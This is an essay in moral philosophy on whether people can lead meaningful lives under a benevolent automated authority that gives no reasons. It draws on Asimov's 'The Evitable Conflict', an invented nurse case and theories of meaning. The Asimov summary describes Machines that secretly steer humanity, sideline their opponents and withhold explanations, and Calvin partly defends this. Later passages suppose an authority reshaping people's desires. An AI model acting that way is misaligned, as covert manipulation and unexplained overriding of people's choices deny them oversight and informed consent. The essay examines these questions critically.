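# Meaning and purpose in life under a benevolent automated authority that does not explain itself

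## The question and the terms it uses

Meaning under a benevolent but unexplained authority is a problem in moral philosophy, closely related to problems in the philosophy of religion and in psychology. The question is whether people can lead meaningful lives, and feel that they do, when an automated system settles their important affairs for their own good without telling them what it is trying to achieve or why it decided as it did. Religious believers have long faced a similar question, since a God may have a plan and not reveal it. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's science-fiction book *I, Robot* (1950), gives an unusually exact statement of the version with machines in charge.

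### Asimov's Machines

In the story, four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world economy. As robots, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Unemployment, famine and war have ended. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces twenty thousand long tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a food plant at Tientsin lays men off. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks for a check of the Machines and learns that no human could do one, because the machines were developed in ten steps, with each generation doing the calculations for the next. When he has the Machine's own decision about steel fed back to it with a request to account for the surplus, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

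Byerley tours the regions and finds that several of the people who have fared badly belong to the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant. The Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning him, and he ended up working as an engineer in the rival's plant, with less pay and responsibility. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, resigned after a cave-in, protesting that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. Byerley infers that the Society's members are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

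Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that he is mistaken and that nothing has gone wrong. Nobody can effectively disobey the Machines, because they treat each act of disobedience as data and allow for it in their next answer. The Machines serve humanity as a whole. Economic collapse would harm humanity most, and the most likely cause of a collapse would be the destruction of the Machines. They are therefore easing their enemies out of positions of influence, with as little harm to each as possible.

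Calvin also thinks the Machine had an explanation and withheld it because people would be worse off for having it. Learning how far the Machines steer human affairs might make them unhappy and hurt their pride. Besides, nobody knows what the ultimate good of humanity requires. It might be a farming world with fewer people, complete urbanisation, or a caste society, and people who value only what they are used to would fight the change if they saw it coming. Byerley objects that mankind has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it has always been at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand.

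Calvin admits that she is guessing. The facts would also fit Machines that had begun to fail, which is what Byerley feared at the start. Her account of the silence concerns only how people would feel. It does not address the Society's complaint that the Machine robs man of his soul, or the mood of the European Vice-Co-ordinator, who compares her region to Greece under Roman rule and calls that condition restful and "a sort of death". The question about meaning is whether such complaints have any merit once everyone is safe and fed.

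### Authority, benevolence and silence

In this report, a system is an *authority* if its decisions settle important matters in people's lives whether or not those people agree. It does not need the power to enforce those decisions. Byerley points out that the Machines cannot enforce anything, but if Calvin is right, they correct for disobedience in advance and the outcome is much the same. The term applies whether or not the system has any right to rule, so it covers a system that seized control of an economy as well as one that a parliament set up by a proper vote.

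An authority is *benevolent* if it aims at the good of the people it governs and mostly achieves it. This excludes a well-meaning system that ruins people and a profit-seeking system that happens to leave them better off. "Mostly" allows for people who lose out, such as Vrasayana, because Calvin's Machines will harm one person slightly to spare a greater number. A benevolent authority may therefore sometimes decide against a person's interests, and if it gives no reasons, she may be unable to tell those decisions from the ones it made for her sake. How anyone could know that an authority is benevolent is a separate and hard question. The question about meaning is clearest if we assume the authority is benevolent and ask what, if anything, is still missing.

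*Unexplained* covers three conditions of differing severity. In the mildest, people know what the authority is for but do not get its reasons for individual decisions. Vrasayana is in this position. Everyone in his world believes that the Machines exist to keep the economy running well, but nobody can tell him why the Machine let a rival open beside him without warning.

An authority may also withhold its overall aim, even while giving good reasons for each decision. Suppose the Machine had truthfully told Vrasayana about extraction costs and the men at Tientsin about the demand for yeast, but both closures were also part of a slow return to a farming civilisation. Each person would have a correct explanation of what had happened to him but would not know the overall aim.

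The most severe condition is an aim beyond human understanding. An authority that withholds its reasons or its aim could choose to disclose them, but disclosure would not help if people could not understand the aim. Calvin describes something close to this when she says that humans lack the infinite factors from which the Machines work. Her case is less severe because anyone can follow the phrase "the good of humanity", even if they cannot grasp the specific content the Machines give it. Asimov offers a human parallel in cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They cannot explain their judgement either, and can only tell the inquirer to look. The parallel is limited because a novice can presumably learn to grade cotton, but nobody can learn to do what the Machines do.

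### Governing aim and assigned purpose

Someone who asks what it is all for may be asking about the authority's aim or about the purpose of her own life. The *governing aim* is what the authority is trying to achieve by governing. An *assigned purpose* is a role or end that someone else sets for a person's life. A water company aims to keep a town supplied without assigning the townspeople a purpose. Likewise, an authority that governs everyone might seek only people's welfare and assign them no role. As far as we can tell from the story, most people under the Machines live this way. Even Vrasayana, whom the Machine moves to a job where he can do no harm, has at most the negative purpose of staying out of the way.

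In religious thought, an authority's aim and a person's role in it usually go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised June 2026) identifies the oldest and most influential God-centred view in the Western tradition as the idea that a life has meaning if and only if it fulfils a purpose that God has assigned to it. On this view, God has a plan for the universe and a person's purpose is to help realise it, so anyone who learned the whole plan would also learn her own purpose. A silent machine's hidden aim need not include a hidden role for each person. Someone could spend years trying to work out what the authority wants of her when it only wants her to be well and has no further use for her. Some people would find that a relief, and others might find it worse than having a secret mission.

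### Meaning in life

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most analytic philosophers who write on the subject ask about meaning *in* life, the meaning that an individual person's life can have. They mostly agree that this meaning is good for its own sake and comes in degrees, so one life, or one decade of a life, may have more of it than another. Their usual examples are love and friendship, understanding and discovery, and creative work, loosely grouped as the good, the true and the beautiful. Theories differ on what makes these things meaningful. A person whose life has less meaning need not count for less morally, so anyone who claims that an authority makes people's lives less meaningful is objecting on their behalf, not looking down on them.

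Meaning differs from happiness. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give a person whatever experiences she liked. A life inside it could surely be happy, but very few philosophers think it would be a promising candidate for a meaningful one. It also seems possible to gain meaning by sacrificing one's own well-being for others. Meaning differs from moral rightness too, since a person can add meaning to her life by becoming an excellent dancer without becoming more moral. These distinctions are conceptual, so someone may still hold that misery or wickedness in fact destroys the meaning of a life, but that claim needs an argument. Likewise, even if a benevolent authority makes people content and treats each of them justly, one can still ask how much meaning their lives have.

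A further question is whether the human race has a point. Some philosophers have offered accounts of how it could have one without God, though it might seem that only a creator with a purpose could provide it. The answer for the species need not apply to its members. Most people's lives might be empty even if the authority were guiding humanity towards a splendid goal, and people might live full lives under an authority that had no such goal.

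Some philosophers hold that asking about the meaning of a life is simply asking for information that makes sense of it, such as a story about it or an explanation of its source and destiny. If they are right, an authority that conceals where it is taking people withholds the meaning of their lives almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several objections. The account does not capture the idea that meaning is good for its own sake; there is no contradiction in holding that something beyond words confers meaning; and an action such as rescuing a child from a burning building seems to have meaning however anyone interprets it. The last objection is the most telling here, because a person can rescue a child under even the most secretive authority. It is therefore better to treat meaning as a value that a life can have and to leave open how the authority's silence affects that value.

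Whether a life has meaning is also a separate question from whether the person living it feels or judges that it does. Psychologists measure this feeling or judgement, called the *sense of meaning*. A life can gain meaning without it, as Van Gogh's plausibly did when his paintings were acclaimed after his death and he could feel nothing about it. People could also have the sense of meaning when their lives lack meaning, since the experience machine could presumably supply this feeling along with all the others. Calvin's Machines look after people's feelings. Even if their silence kept everyone cheerful and convinced that their lives mattered, this would not establish that those lives had meaning.

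### The nurse

The people who lose out in Asimov's story are directors and engineers, several of them sworn enemies of the Machines. An invented case about an ordinary person is easier to reason about. A nurse lives in a country where an authority decides all hospital postings. She applies to move to another city. The authority refuses, gives no reason, and does not reconsider. She stays where she is, and three years later she is doing well. She likes her ward, has close friends in the town, and is in good health.

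She knows that the authority refused her request without giving a reason, and that her life has since gone well. She does not know whether it refused for her sake, for the sake of patients who would otherwise have been short of a nurse, or because of a mistake in her file. She cannot tell whether she is well because of the refusal or in spite of it, since she does not know how she would have fared in the other city. She also does not know what the authority ultimately wants, or whether it has any role in mind for her.

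Her three good years are little evidence that the authority foresaw them. She would expect them if it had, but she might expect roughly the same if it had drawn lots, since a capable nurse with a gift for friendship may do well in either of two towns.

Her ignorance can take any of the forms described above. She may know that the authority exists to keep people healthy, but not why it refused her. She may know why, say because her ward is short of staff, but not what the whole pattern of postings is for. Or the full answer may be one that no human could follow. In each case she gives her patients the same care, but how she feels about giving it may change once she begins to wonder why she is there.

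### Automated systems already in use

Parts of this case already exist. Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) uses the term for automated computational systems used to exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Examples include systems that help allocate visas, welfare, healthcare and loans. Lazar measures such power by its degree (how large the effects on a person are), scope (how much of her life it reaches) and concentration (how many people are subject to it). The nurse's authority ranks high on all three, while most present systems reach much less of anyone's life.

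Lazar also asks who holds the power. If the people who deploy a system effectively control it, the system is their tool and they hold the power. If it runs on what it has itself learned, at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, perhaps it exercises power in its own right. He was more hesitant in an earlier handout, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, where he allowed that automatic authorities perhaps do not exercise power themselves. The difference matters to the nurse because, if the system is a tool, an official may know the reason. The handout also describes automatic authorities as often secret, highly complex and intrinsically inscrutable. This inscrutability concerns how a system reaches its results, so a person may know a system's aim without understanding its workings. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*,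 makes explanation a duty of those who hold such power.

Uber uses automated systems to exercise power over its drivers, but this is not benevolent authority, because the company screens them for fraud and low ratings rather than governing them for their own good. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequately informing the drivers, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber replied that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It has since appealed, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes.

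A closer parallel is the algorithm that matches supply teachers to posts in Italian schools. *Caos supplenze, bollettini corretti dopo le nomine* (2026), a news article, reports that in September 2026 some local offices published appointments and then corrected or annulled them within hours or days. A union official said that some teachers in Agrigento had already arranged lodgings and travel, and that at least one was on the ship to Lampedusa when the earlier posting turned out to be void. The article attributes the corrections to errors in the data or in office work, and not necessarily to the algorithm. It also reports a complaint like the nurse's, that a teacher who sees a colleague with apparently fewer points get the post cannot always tell why from the published list. The colleague may have had a reserved place or a right of precedence. But the teacher knows that the system is there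 to staff the schools, and she can ask to see the records.

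## What makes a life meaningful, and what such an authority could take away

The nurse did not get to choose her city, and nobody has told her why. Whether this makes her life less meaningful depends on what gives a life meaning. Leaving aside purpose theory, which holds that meaning comes from God's plan, philosophers mainly disagree about whether it comes from a person's own attitudes, the worth of what she does, or some combination of the two. The answer affects whether the nurse has lost anything and, if she has, whether that is because the authority chose for her or because it did not explain its choice.

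### Subjectivism

Subjectivists hold that a life has meaning because of the attitudes of the person living it. Harry Frankfurt, in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), argued that people bring meaning into the world by caring about things. In his sense, a person cares about something if she wants it and wants to go on wanting it. Love is the most authoritative kind of caring. She cannot start or stop loving at will, and love gives her ends she pursues for their own sake. Andrew Barrett, in *Meaningful loving* (2008), criticises Frankfurt for holding that our lives are meaningful as long as we love "something, anything".

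A subjectivist can accept that some things have objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone wanting or liking them. As Parmer points out in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, she need only hold that some things without objective value can also make a person's life meaningful for that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, much of the view's appeal comes from doubts about whether objective value exists. Subjectivism also fits the thought that a meaningful life is true to the person living it and gives her in particular a reason to get out of bed.

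On this view the nurse is doing well, since she likes her ward and has close friends. The refusal deprived her of whatever she cared about in the other city. That loss could be large if she wanted to live near a sister, but it was probably small if she only wanted a change. The silence harms her only if she cares about knowing the reason or if her doubts spoil something else she cares about. But an authority could remove either loss by changing what she cares about, and it is hard to believe this would always leave her life as meaningful as before.

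### Taylor's Sisyphus

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. Richard Taylor, in his essay *The Meaning of Life*, from his book *Good and Evil* (1970), treats this as a perfect image of meaninglessness. The labour is meaningless because nothing comes of it, not because it is hard, and rolling a pebble would be just as pointless as rolling a boulder. It would have a point if the stones stayed at the top and were used to build a beautiful and lasting temple.

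Taylor then leaves out the temple and changes Sisyphus instead. The gods, having "waxed perversely merciful", put a substance in his veins that makes him want above all to roll stones. The stones still roll back, but he now has what he wants, for ever, and feels that he has entered heaven.

At first Taylor says that this adds no meaning, but by the end of the essay he prefers it to the temple. A Sisyphus who finished the temple after ages of hated toil would have nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor thinks would be infinitely boring. Most of what people build crumbles anyway, yet their lives did not seem pointless to them while they were building. For Taylor, the important thing is having something to do and the will to do it. He concludes that meaning comes from within us and that nobody else gives it to us.

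This conclusion is odd, because in the story the gods supply the desire. Taylor would presumably reply that nobody chooses their deepest desires. He thinks people are much like birds, which migrate every year by nature. But if it makes no difference whether nature or a god implanted the desire, it should make no difference if a machine did. An authority with the right drug could then give any life meaning. It would hardly need to explain itself, since people so absorbed in their tasks would have little reason to ask.

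Taylor also says in his essay that the migrating birds would gain nothing from a cage with plenty of food and protection, because flying is what counts for them. A benevolent authority that did everything for people but left their desires alone would be putting them in such a cage. On his view, strangely, it would do less damage if it also changed their desires so that they liked having everything done for them.

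### Whether an authority could manufacture meaning

Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely being compelled to do it. If Sisyphus felt driven to roll stones but wished he didn't, he would not care about it in Frankfurt's sense. But gods who can implant a desire can presumably also implant the wish to keep it, so the distinction probably gives Frankfurt no advantage over Taylor. Nor can Frankfurt object that Sisyphus never chose to love stones, since on his account nobody can simply choose what to love.

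A subjectivist could add that a desire counts only if the person came by it in the right way. She would then have to say which ways are right, since parents and teachers also shape what people want. Taylor mentions one plausible difference in passing. A substance in his veins reconciles Sisyphus to his task, without any reasoning or persuasion. A good teacher of nursing can show her students why the work is worth doing and let them judge for themselves. An authority that gave no reasons could not do this. It could change people's desires only by other means, such as drugs, habit or control over what they see.

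Objectivists think that a better history would not solve the problem, because people can love worthless things without anyone's interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia collects their examples, which include keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, practising long-distance spitting and collecting a big ball of string. Someone could love any of these, succeed at it, and still seem to have missed something. *The Meaning of Life*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the case of a person who finds fulfilment in torturing people. Some subjectivists accept these consequences, and can say that the torturer's life is both meaningful and immoral, since meaning and morality are different values.

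That reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept when someone else has picked the hobby. Suppose the authority no longer needs nurses and gives this one a passion for counting her hairs. She is as devoted to it as she was to her patients. If devotion is all that matters, her life has as much meaning as before, but I doubt many people would agree. Some other subjectivists require a different attitude, such as judging that one has good reason to value something, and others appeal to the values of a whole community. But a sufficiently powerful authority could shape those attitudes and values too.

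By the time of *Time and Life's Meaning* (1987), Taylor himself no longer thought that the implanted desire was enough to make a life meaningful. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he held that only creative lives are meaningful.

Objectivism also faces an awkward case, described in the Internet Encyclopedia, of a man with autism who is not a plumber but whose life revolves around pipes. Pipes give him goals, enjoyment and a kind of coherence, and it seems harsh to say that he gets no meaning from them. An authority convinced of objectivism might move him to something it considered more worthwhile and leave him with a less meaningful life.

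### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend, and has forgotten the tank. Nozick thought we have reasons not to plug in. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave, kind or much of anything else. We also want contact with a reality deeper than what people have made.

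If he is right, the nurse's contentment is not enough to make her life meaningful. But unlike someone in a tank, she has real patients, and some of them recover because of her. She understands the work she is doing in this town even though she does not know why she is there.

In a variant of the case, she does not know even that. The authority could treat her patients better without her and keeps the ward open only because it has worked out that she needs to feel needed. Her days would feel just as they do now, but her situation would be somewhat closer to that of someone in the tank. An authority that looks after people's feelings, as Calvin says Asimov's Machines do, might well do this. Its silence would then leave her without a way to check that her work is what it seems. Her work still has worth if it is real, but her confidence in it rests partly on an authority that will not answer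 questions.

### Objectivism

Objectivists hold that some activities are worthwhile in themselves, whatever anyone thinks of them, and that a life gets meaning at least partly from these. Consequentialists, who have the simplest version of this view, think a life is meaningful to the extent that it makes the world better, for instance by improving people's lives. In their view, a person's feelings about her work matter only because they affect how well she does it and what good comes of it.

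The nurse's life rates highly on this measure. If the authority sends nurses wherever they will do the most good, the refusal may even have made her life more meaningful. That gain counts even if she doesn't know about it or the reason for the refusal.

It is less clear how much of the good is hers. Asimov's Machines take disobedience into account when they make their next decision, and an authority that assigns nurses would presumably do the same with hard work. If she does so well that her ward can manage with fewer staff, the authority can send a colleague elsewhere. Her extra effort then benefits patients she will never see, in a hospital she has never heard of. But if the authority would have achieved the same total without her by posting someone else, a strict consequentialist may have to say that she added little. She could draw on a suggestion from another debate, reported in the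 Stanford Encyclopedia, that even someone who cannot increase the total amount of value might get meaning from being the source of some of it.

Thaddeus Metz rejects the theory that only good consequences matter. He summarises his own "fundamentality theory" in *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), a collection edited by Masahiro Morioka. He holds, roughly, that a life is meaningful insofar as a person uses her reason in a sophisticated way and directs it towards the basic conditions of human existence. These conditions explain much else about human life, as being H2O explains much about water. Metz's examples include gravity and light in our environment, communication and labour in the development of the species, and practical reasoning and community in the course of a society. A person can engage with these conditions by discovering, protecting or expressing respect for them. Metz intends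 the theory to explain why morality, knowledge and art are central to meaning.

Nursing plausibly qualifies, since it takes judgement and protects people's ability to live and work with others. The authority would take more from people whose work is to reason about how a society should run, such as reformers and planners. They might still write and argue, but the authority would decide how the society runs.

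Metz's theory also gives a reason to object to the authority's silence, apart from hurt feelings. If an authority settles the important matters in everyone's lives, its aim explains a great deal about how people live. By his test, that aim would be among the basic conditions of their existence. An authority that hides its aim therefore puts one of the most important things to understand out of reach. People could try to work it out, as earlier scientists worked out gravity, but nobody was hiding gravity from those scientists. The loss would be small for most nurses but large for a historian.

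### Wolf's hybrid view

Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007), thinks that subjectivists and objectivists are each half right. In her words, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love something worthy of love and actively engage with it, not merely admire it. On her view, a life lacks meaning if the person is bored by everything she does, however valuable her work, or if she lives for Sudoku puzzles or for copying out *War and Peace* by hand.

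Wolf can imagine only two ways that Taylor's drugged Sisyphus could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug deludes him into seeing something in it that is not there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices how futile it is. In both cases he is worse off in at least one respect, even if he is happier. She prefers the first explanation, because she thinks that finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as good or worthwhile. If she is right, an authority could not make people find pointless work fulfilling without damaging their judgement, and an authority that did so would be hard to call benevolent.

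Wolf's argument does not rule out every kind of desire-shaping. If the authority had given the nurse her love of nursing, she would not be deluded, because nursing is worthwhile, and her mind might be as sharp as ever. All of Wolf's conditions would hold. There may still be a serious objection to what the authority did, but it would have to concern her autonomy. So on Wolf's view, an authority could not make just any life meaningful by shaping desires, but it could apparently do so for many lives if it chose the objects of those desires well.

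The authority's silence matters more. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone-rolling, unknown to him, scares away vultures that would otherwise bring terror and disease to a nearby community. If he does not care about this benefit, she finds it hard to see how it could make his life more meaningful. Similarly, the nurse's posting may be part of a plan to end some disease within a generation. A consequentialist would say that her part in this plan adds meaning to her life, but for Wolf it adds nothing as long as she does not know the plan exists. Her life still gets meaning from the patients she knows and cares about.

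Telling her would not be enough by itself. Wolf mentions conscripted soldiers and assembly-line workers who may know that their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning, because they cannot identify with the work or take pride in it. The nurse would also have to come to care about ending the disease, and an explanation would at least give her the chance to do so.

People also lose something when someone else chooses for them. John Partridge, in *Affinity, Worth, and Fecundity* (2020), discusses Wolf's advice to consider whether caring about something would create value that would not otherwise exist. A nurse might know that she could build up a hospice in the other city because she grew up there and people would trust her. An authority that compared only staffing levels would miss this. Wolf, in *Meaning in Life* (2014), denies that anyone can settle what is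 worthy of love from a totally neutral and impersonal point of view, so more data might not correct the mistake.

Some objectivists doubt that love is necessary for meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a Mother Teresa who is bored by her charity work and feels alienated from it. Her life still seems to have some meaning, though it would have more if she took pride in what she did. Metz and others take this view. If they are right, even a nurse who resented her posting for thirty years would have some meaning in her life because she cared for her patients.

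### Whether one has to do something

Most objectivist theories require a person to exercise agency to gain meaning. This usually means making choices, but deliberating or coming to see things in a certain way may also count. The requirement helps explain what is wrong with the tank, where a person only thinks she is acting.

It counts less clearly against the nurse's authority. She exercises agency when she decides at four in the morning which patient to see first, just as she would in choosing a city. The authority has taken over a few large decisions but left her thousands of small ones. The Internet Encyclopedia suggests that meaning may also require a person to live "on purpose", with her will sufficiently engaged. Someone who never decides anything bigger than the order of her rounds might not meet that requirement.

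Agency also matters to sacrifice. Someone who volunteers for a dull life so that many others can be spared one may be making a meaningful sacrifice. Suppose the authority kept the nurse where she was because patients there would otherwise have gone without care. She bore the same kind of loss as a volunteer, but she did not make a sacrifice, because she did not know that patients depended on her staying. If the authority had told her, she might have endorsed the decision even if she could not change it, and her three years on the ward would have been partly her gift to those patients.

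Some philosophers now deny that meaning always depends on agency. Attoe and Seachris argue that being loved can give a life some meaning, as loving can. Scripter (2025) argues that mere rest can be a source of meaning. If they are right, people under the authority have more sources of meaning than most objectivists allow. The nurse's friends can love her wherever she is posted. Taylor thought that resting for eternity would be hell, but a nurse's retirement lasts only for the rest of her life.

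It is more doubtful whether the authority could be one of those who love her. Frankfurt describes love as directed at a particular person. The authority may want her to do well only as it wants every nurse to do well, and it may have turned down her request for the sake of people she has never met. Since it does not explain its decisions, she cannot count them as signs of affection.

### Meaning as making sense

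The intelligibility view holds that a life's meaning is whatever makes sense of it, which requires a wider frame that the life can fit into. The Internet Encyclopedia compares this to the way a word fits into a sentence or a note into a symphony. A parent who walks in on her children fighting and asks "What is the meaning of this?" wants to know what led up to the fight. People who ask what their lives mean may want something similar. Alasdair MacIntyre observes that people who call their lives meaningless are often complaining that the story of their lives has become unintelligible to them and is not heading anywhere.

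On this view, how much the nurse loses depends on how wide a context her life has to make sense in. Her life makes good sense within her ward and her town, apart from one episode, and most lives contain a few like that. If the authority hid only its overall aim, she could account for every episode but not for the whole. An aim beyond human understanding would be worse, because people would be no wiser even if the authority announced it. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer called Deep Thought gives 42 as the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. The answer is useless to the people who built the machine because they never really knew what they were asking.

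The shape of a life may matter too. Hasko von Kriegstein, writing in Morioka's collection, reports Metz's suggestion that a life has more meaning if its bad stretches lead to good ones, as when someone learns from her mistakes. An authority that steers people away from mistakes gives them less to learn from. The nurse might like to describe the refusal as a setback she turned to good use, but she does not know whether it led to anything good. Her ignorance does not remove the meaning if it lies in how the events of her life are actually connected, but if it lies in the story someone could tell about them, she needs facts that only the authority has.

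Nozick later gave an argument for a possibility that opposes the intelligibility view, that something ineffable confers meaning. A marriage may get its importance from the person one is married to, and that person's importance may come from his work, which must get its importance from somewhere too. As long as each thing is limited, we can ask what lies beyond it. Only something without limits, which many would call God, would end the questions, and nothing wider could explain it.

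This argument does not help an authority whose aim nobody can grasp, because it requires something unlimited, and a machine is limited however far its calculations exceed ours. We could still ask what makes its aim important. The argument is also open to dispute, since a limited thing might be meaningful in itself or get its meaning from something beautiful, as Nozick came to think. Either way, it gives the nurse no reason to think that the authority's silence hides a source of meaning.

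The table shows what the nurse would lose on each theory, assuming that the authority is benevolent and that her patients really need her.

| Theory | Loss because someone else decides | Loss because the authority gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism (Frankfurt, early Taylor) | Whatever she cared about in the other city, unless the authority changes what she cares about | None, unless she cares about knowing or her doubts spoil something else she cares about |
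| Consequentialist objectivism | None, if she does at least as much good where she is | None, if the results are the same |
| Metz's fundamentality theory | Chances to use her reason on large questions that the authority now settles | The chance to understand something that explains much of her life |
| Wolf's hybrid view | Chances to pursue worthy things that she loves, or would have come to love | Any meaning she could have gained by caring about the hidden good that her work serves |
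| Intelligibility view | None directly, since she can make sense of a life that she did not choose | An account of the refusal, or of her life as a whole if the authority hides its aim |

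## Serving a purpose that someone else has assigned

On all the theories compared so far, the nurse's life gets its meaning from what she does, cares about or understands, and the authority matters only because it can help or hinder her. According to purpose theory, meaning comes instead from someone else's intention. People who hold this theory have God in mind. If the authority's intentions could also give a life meaning, the nurse might be leading a very meaningful life without knowing it, just by doing what the authority wants.

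### Purpose theory

Purpose theory holds that a life is meaningful insofar as a person fulfils a purpose that God has assigned. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, points out that this theory does not imply that God exists. An atheist can accept it and conclude that all our lives are meaningless. A purpose theorist can also hold that right and wrong do not depend on God's will, or that nobody survives death.

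An assigned purpose gives a person's life meaning only if the person fulfils it. Kurt Baier, who attacked purpose theory in his lecture *The Meaning of Life* (1957), thought it implied that God's plan guarantees every life some significance. Metz replies that most purpose theorists think we can fail to fulfil our purpose, and that we must fulfil it by our own free choice. If God caused everyone to choose as he wished, the theory could no longer account for some lives having more meaning than others. Asimov's Machines raise a similar problem, because if even disobedience ends up serving the plan, everyone serves it.

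The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the extreme view that no life has any meaning without God from the moderate view that God makes a greater kind of meaning possible. In recent work, most supporters take the moderate view, largely because the lives of Einstein, Mandela and Picasso seem meaningful whether or not there is a God. Richard Swinburne, for example, thinks that having a part in God's plan gives a life cosmic significance, rather than significance limited in time and space.

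It is hard to see how a machine's purpose could give life meaning in the way God's purpose might. According to the Encyclopedia, the most influential argument for purpose theory is that only God's purpose could be the source of universal moral rules, or of objective value in general. This is implausible for a machine, since cruelty would be wrong whatever the machine intended. Metz prefers to explain why God alone might give life meaning by saying that God is timeless, unchanging, unlimited and without parts. But he doubts that such a being could have purposes at all, because adopting an aim and acting on it seem to take time and involve change. A machine can pursue aims, but it has none of the features that would make it a unique source of meaning. Its purposes for people are more like those of a parent or an employer, and whether serving them adds meaning must depend on what those purposes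 are.

The size of the plan does not settle the matter either. Philip Goff argues in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) that contributing even slightly to the good purposes of the whole of reality would be about as big a difference as anyone could make. Charles Repp replies in *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (Blog of the APA, 2024) that a voter's contribution to a candidate's election does not grow with the number of other supporters. Likewise, the nurse does no more for her patients if the plan that put her on the ward covers a continent rather than a county.

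### Baier's objection

Baier's main objection is that assigning a person a purpose degrades her. We do not disparage a dog, he says, by remarking that it has no purpose, such as herding sheep or guarding a house. But a guest at a garden party who asks a man in livery "What is your purpose?" insults him. The question reduces the man to "the level of a gadget, a domestic animal, or perhaps a slave", because it implies that other people set his goals and that his own wishes count for little or nothing. Baier thinks purpose theory degrades all of us in the same way, by treating us as things God made for a job.

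The authority's benevolence does not answer Baier's objection. The trouble, in Kant's terms, is treating a person merely as a means, by using her capacity for choice as a tool for an end she does not share. As Metz points out, Baier is not complaining that God's purpose would be selfish or bad for us. Even if serving it did the man in livery good, assigning it to him would still be insulting, and paternalistic as well. Nor does Baier object to regarding people as useful. Few people mind when a stranger asks what they do for a living, which is in effect asking how they contribute to society.

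The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear what follows if Baier is right. A morally perfect God might never assign us purposes, or might assign them but we could get no meaning from fulfilling them. The first conclusion does not carry over to a machine, which can be mostly benevolent and still treat people with disrespect. The second needs a further argument. A slave whose owner orders her to look after the sick suffers a grave wrong, yet her care for them may still give her life some meaning. That meaning comes from the patients and what she does for them, not from the owner's purpose. Baier's objection may therefore show that an authority wrongs people by assigning them roles, but not that this makes their lives less meaningful.

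### Four kinds of disrespect

Metz grants, for the sake of argument, that even God would have to respect our ability to make our own decisions. He considers four ways assigning us a purpose might fail to respect it: coercion, exploitation, condescension and creating people for the wrong reason.

One objection is that God would coerce us if he threatened us with hell for failing at the purpose he assigned. Metz replies that some threats are respectful. A state that punishes criminals because they deserve it also threatens would-be criminals, but this is no injustice if the laws and punishments are just. God could punish immorality in the same way. He could not respectfully punish it forever, since no finite wrong deserves that. Metz therefore thinks the purpose theorist must give up eternal damnation. His reply also seems to require that people know what they must do. If the authority demoted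 nurses for failing at a purpose it had never disclosed, they would hardly deserve the demotion.

Metz thinks that whether the promise of heaven is exploitative depends on what God requires in return. It is exploitative to offer a starving woman food in exchange for sex or a kidney, but much less clearly so to offer it in exchange for part-time work at a soup kitchen. If God asks only that we act morally, he can reward us with eternal bliss without exploiting us. An authority that controls housing and medical care also makes offers that people can hardly refuse. By Metz's test, people who do not know their purpose cannot tell whether the authority exploits them, because they do not know what they are doing for it in return.

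The charge about creation concerns God's motives. Suppose a couple has a child because they want a musician in the family. Having her for that reason seems disrespectful, even if they never push her towards music. Baier might say that nobody should create a rational being for any purpose other than for her to pursue her own purposes. Metz finds this too strict, because someone who has a child to bring another moral person into the world need not dishonour her, provided he relies only on reasoning and requests. The authority did not create the nurse, so this charge would apply to it only if it also arranged births, say by matching couples to prevent a future shortage of nurses.

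Condescension comes closest to what Baier had in mind, since nobody threatens the man in livery or makes him an unfair offer. Metz concedes that God might sound patronising if he told each of us that we existed because he had something for us to do. But God could add that he would like us to be moral, that he cannot make us choose this freely, and that the choice is valuable only if it is free. He would therefore have to ask us, and Metz says he might even add "please". Similarly, a father could tell his adult daughter that he raised her so that there would be another good person on the planet, and that he hopes she will share this aim. On this account, an assigned purpose is a request that a person can understand and turn down.

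### When nobody asks

Metz assumes that a God who wanted us to fulfil a purpose would have to tell us about it. An authority that keeps its purposes to itself does not openly insult people, but it does not ask for their agreement either, so Metz's reply to Baier does not apply to it.

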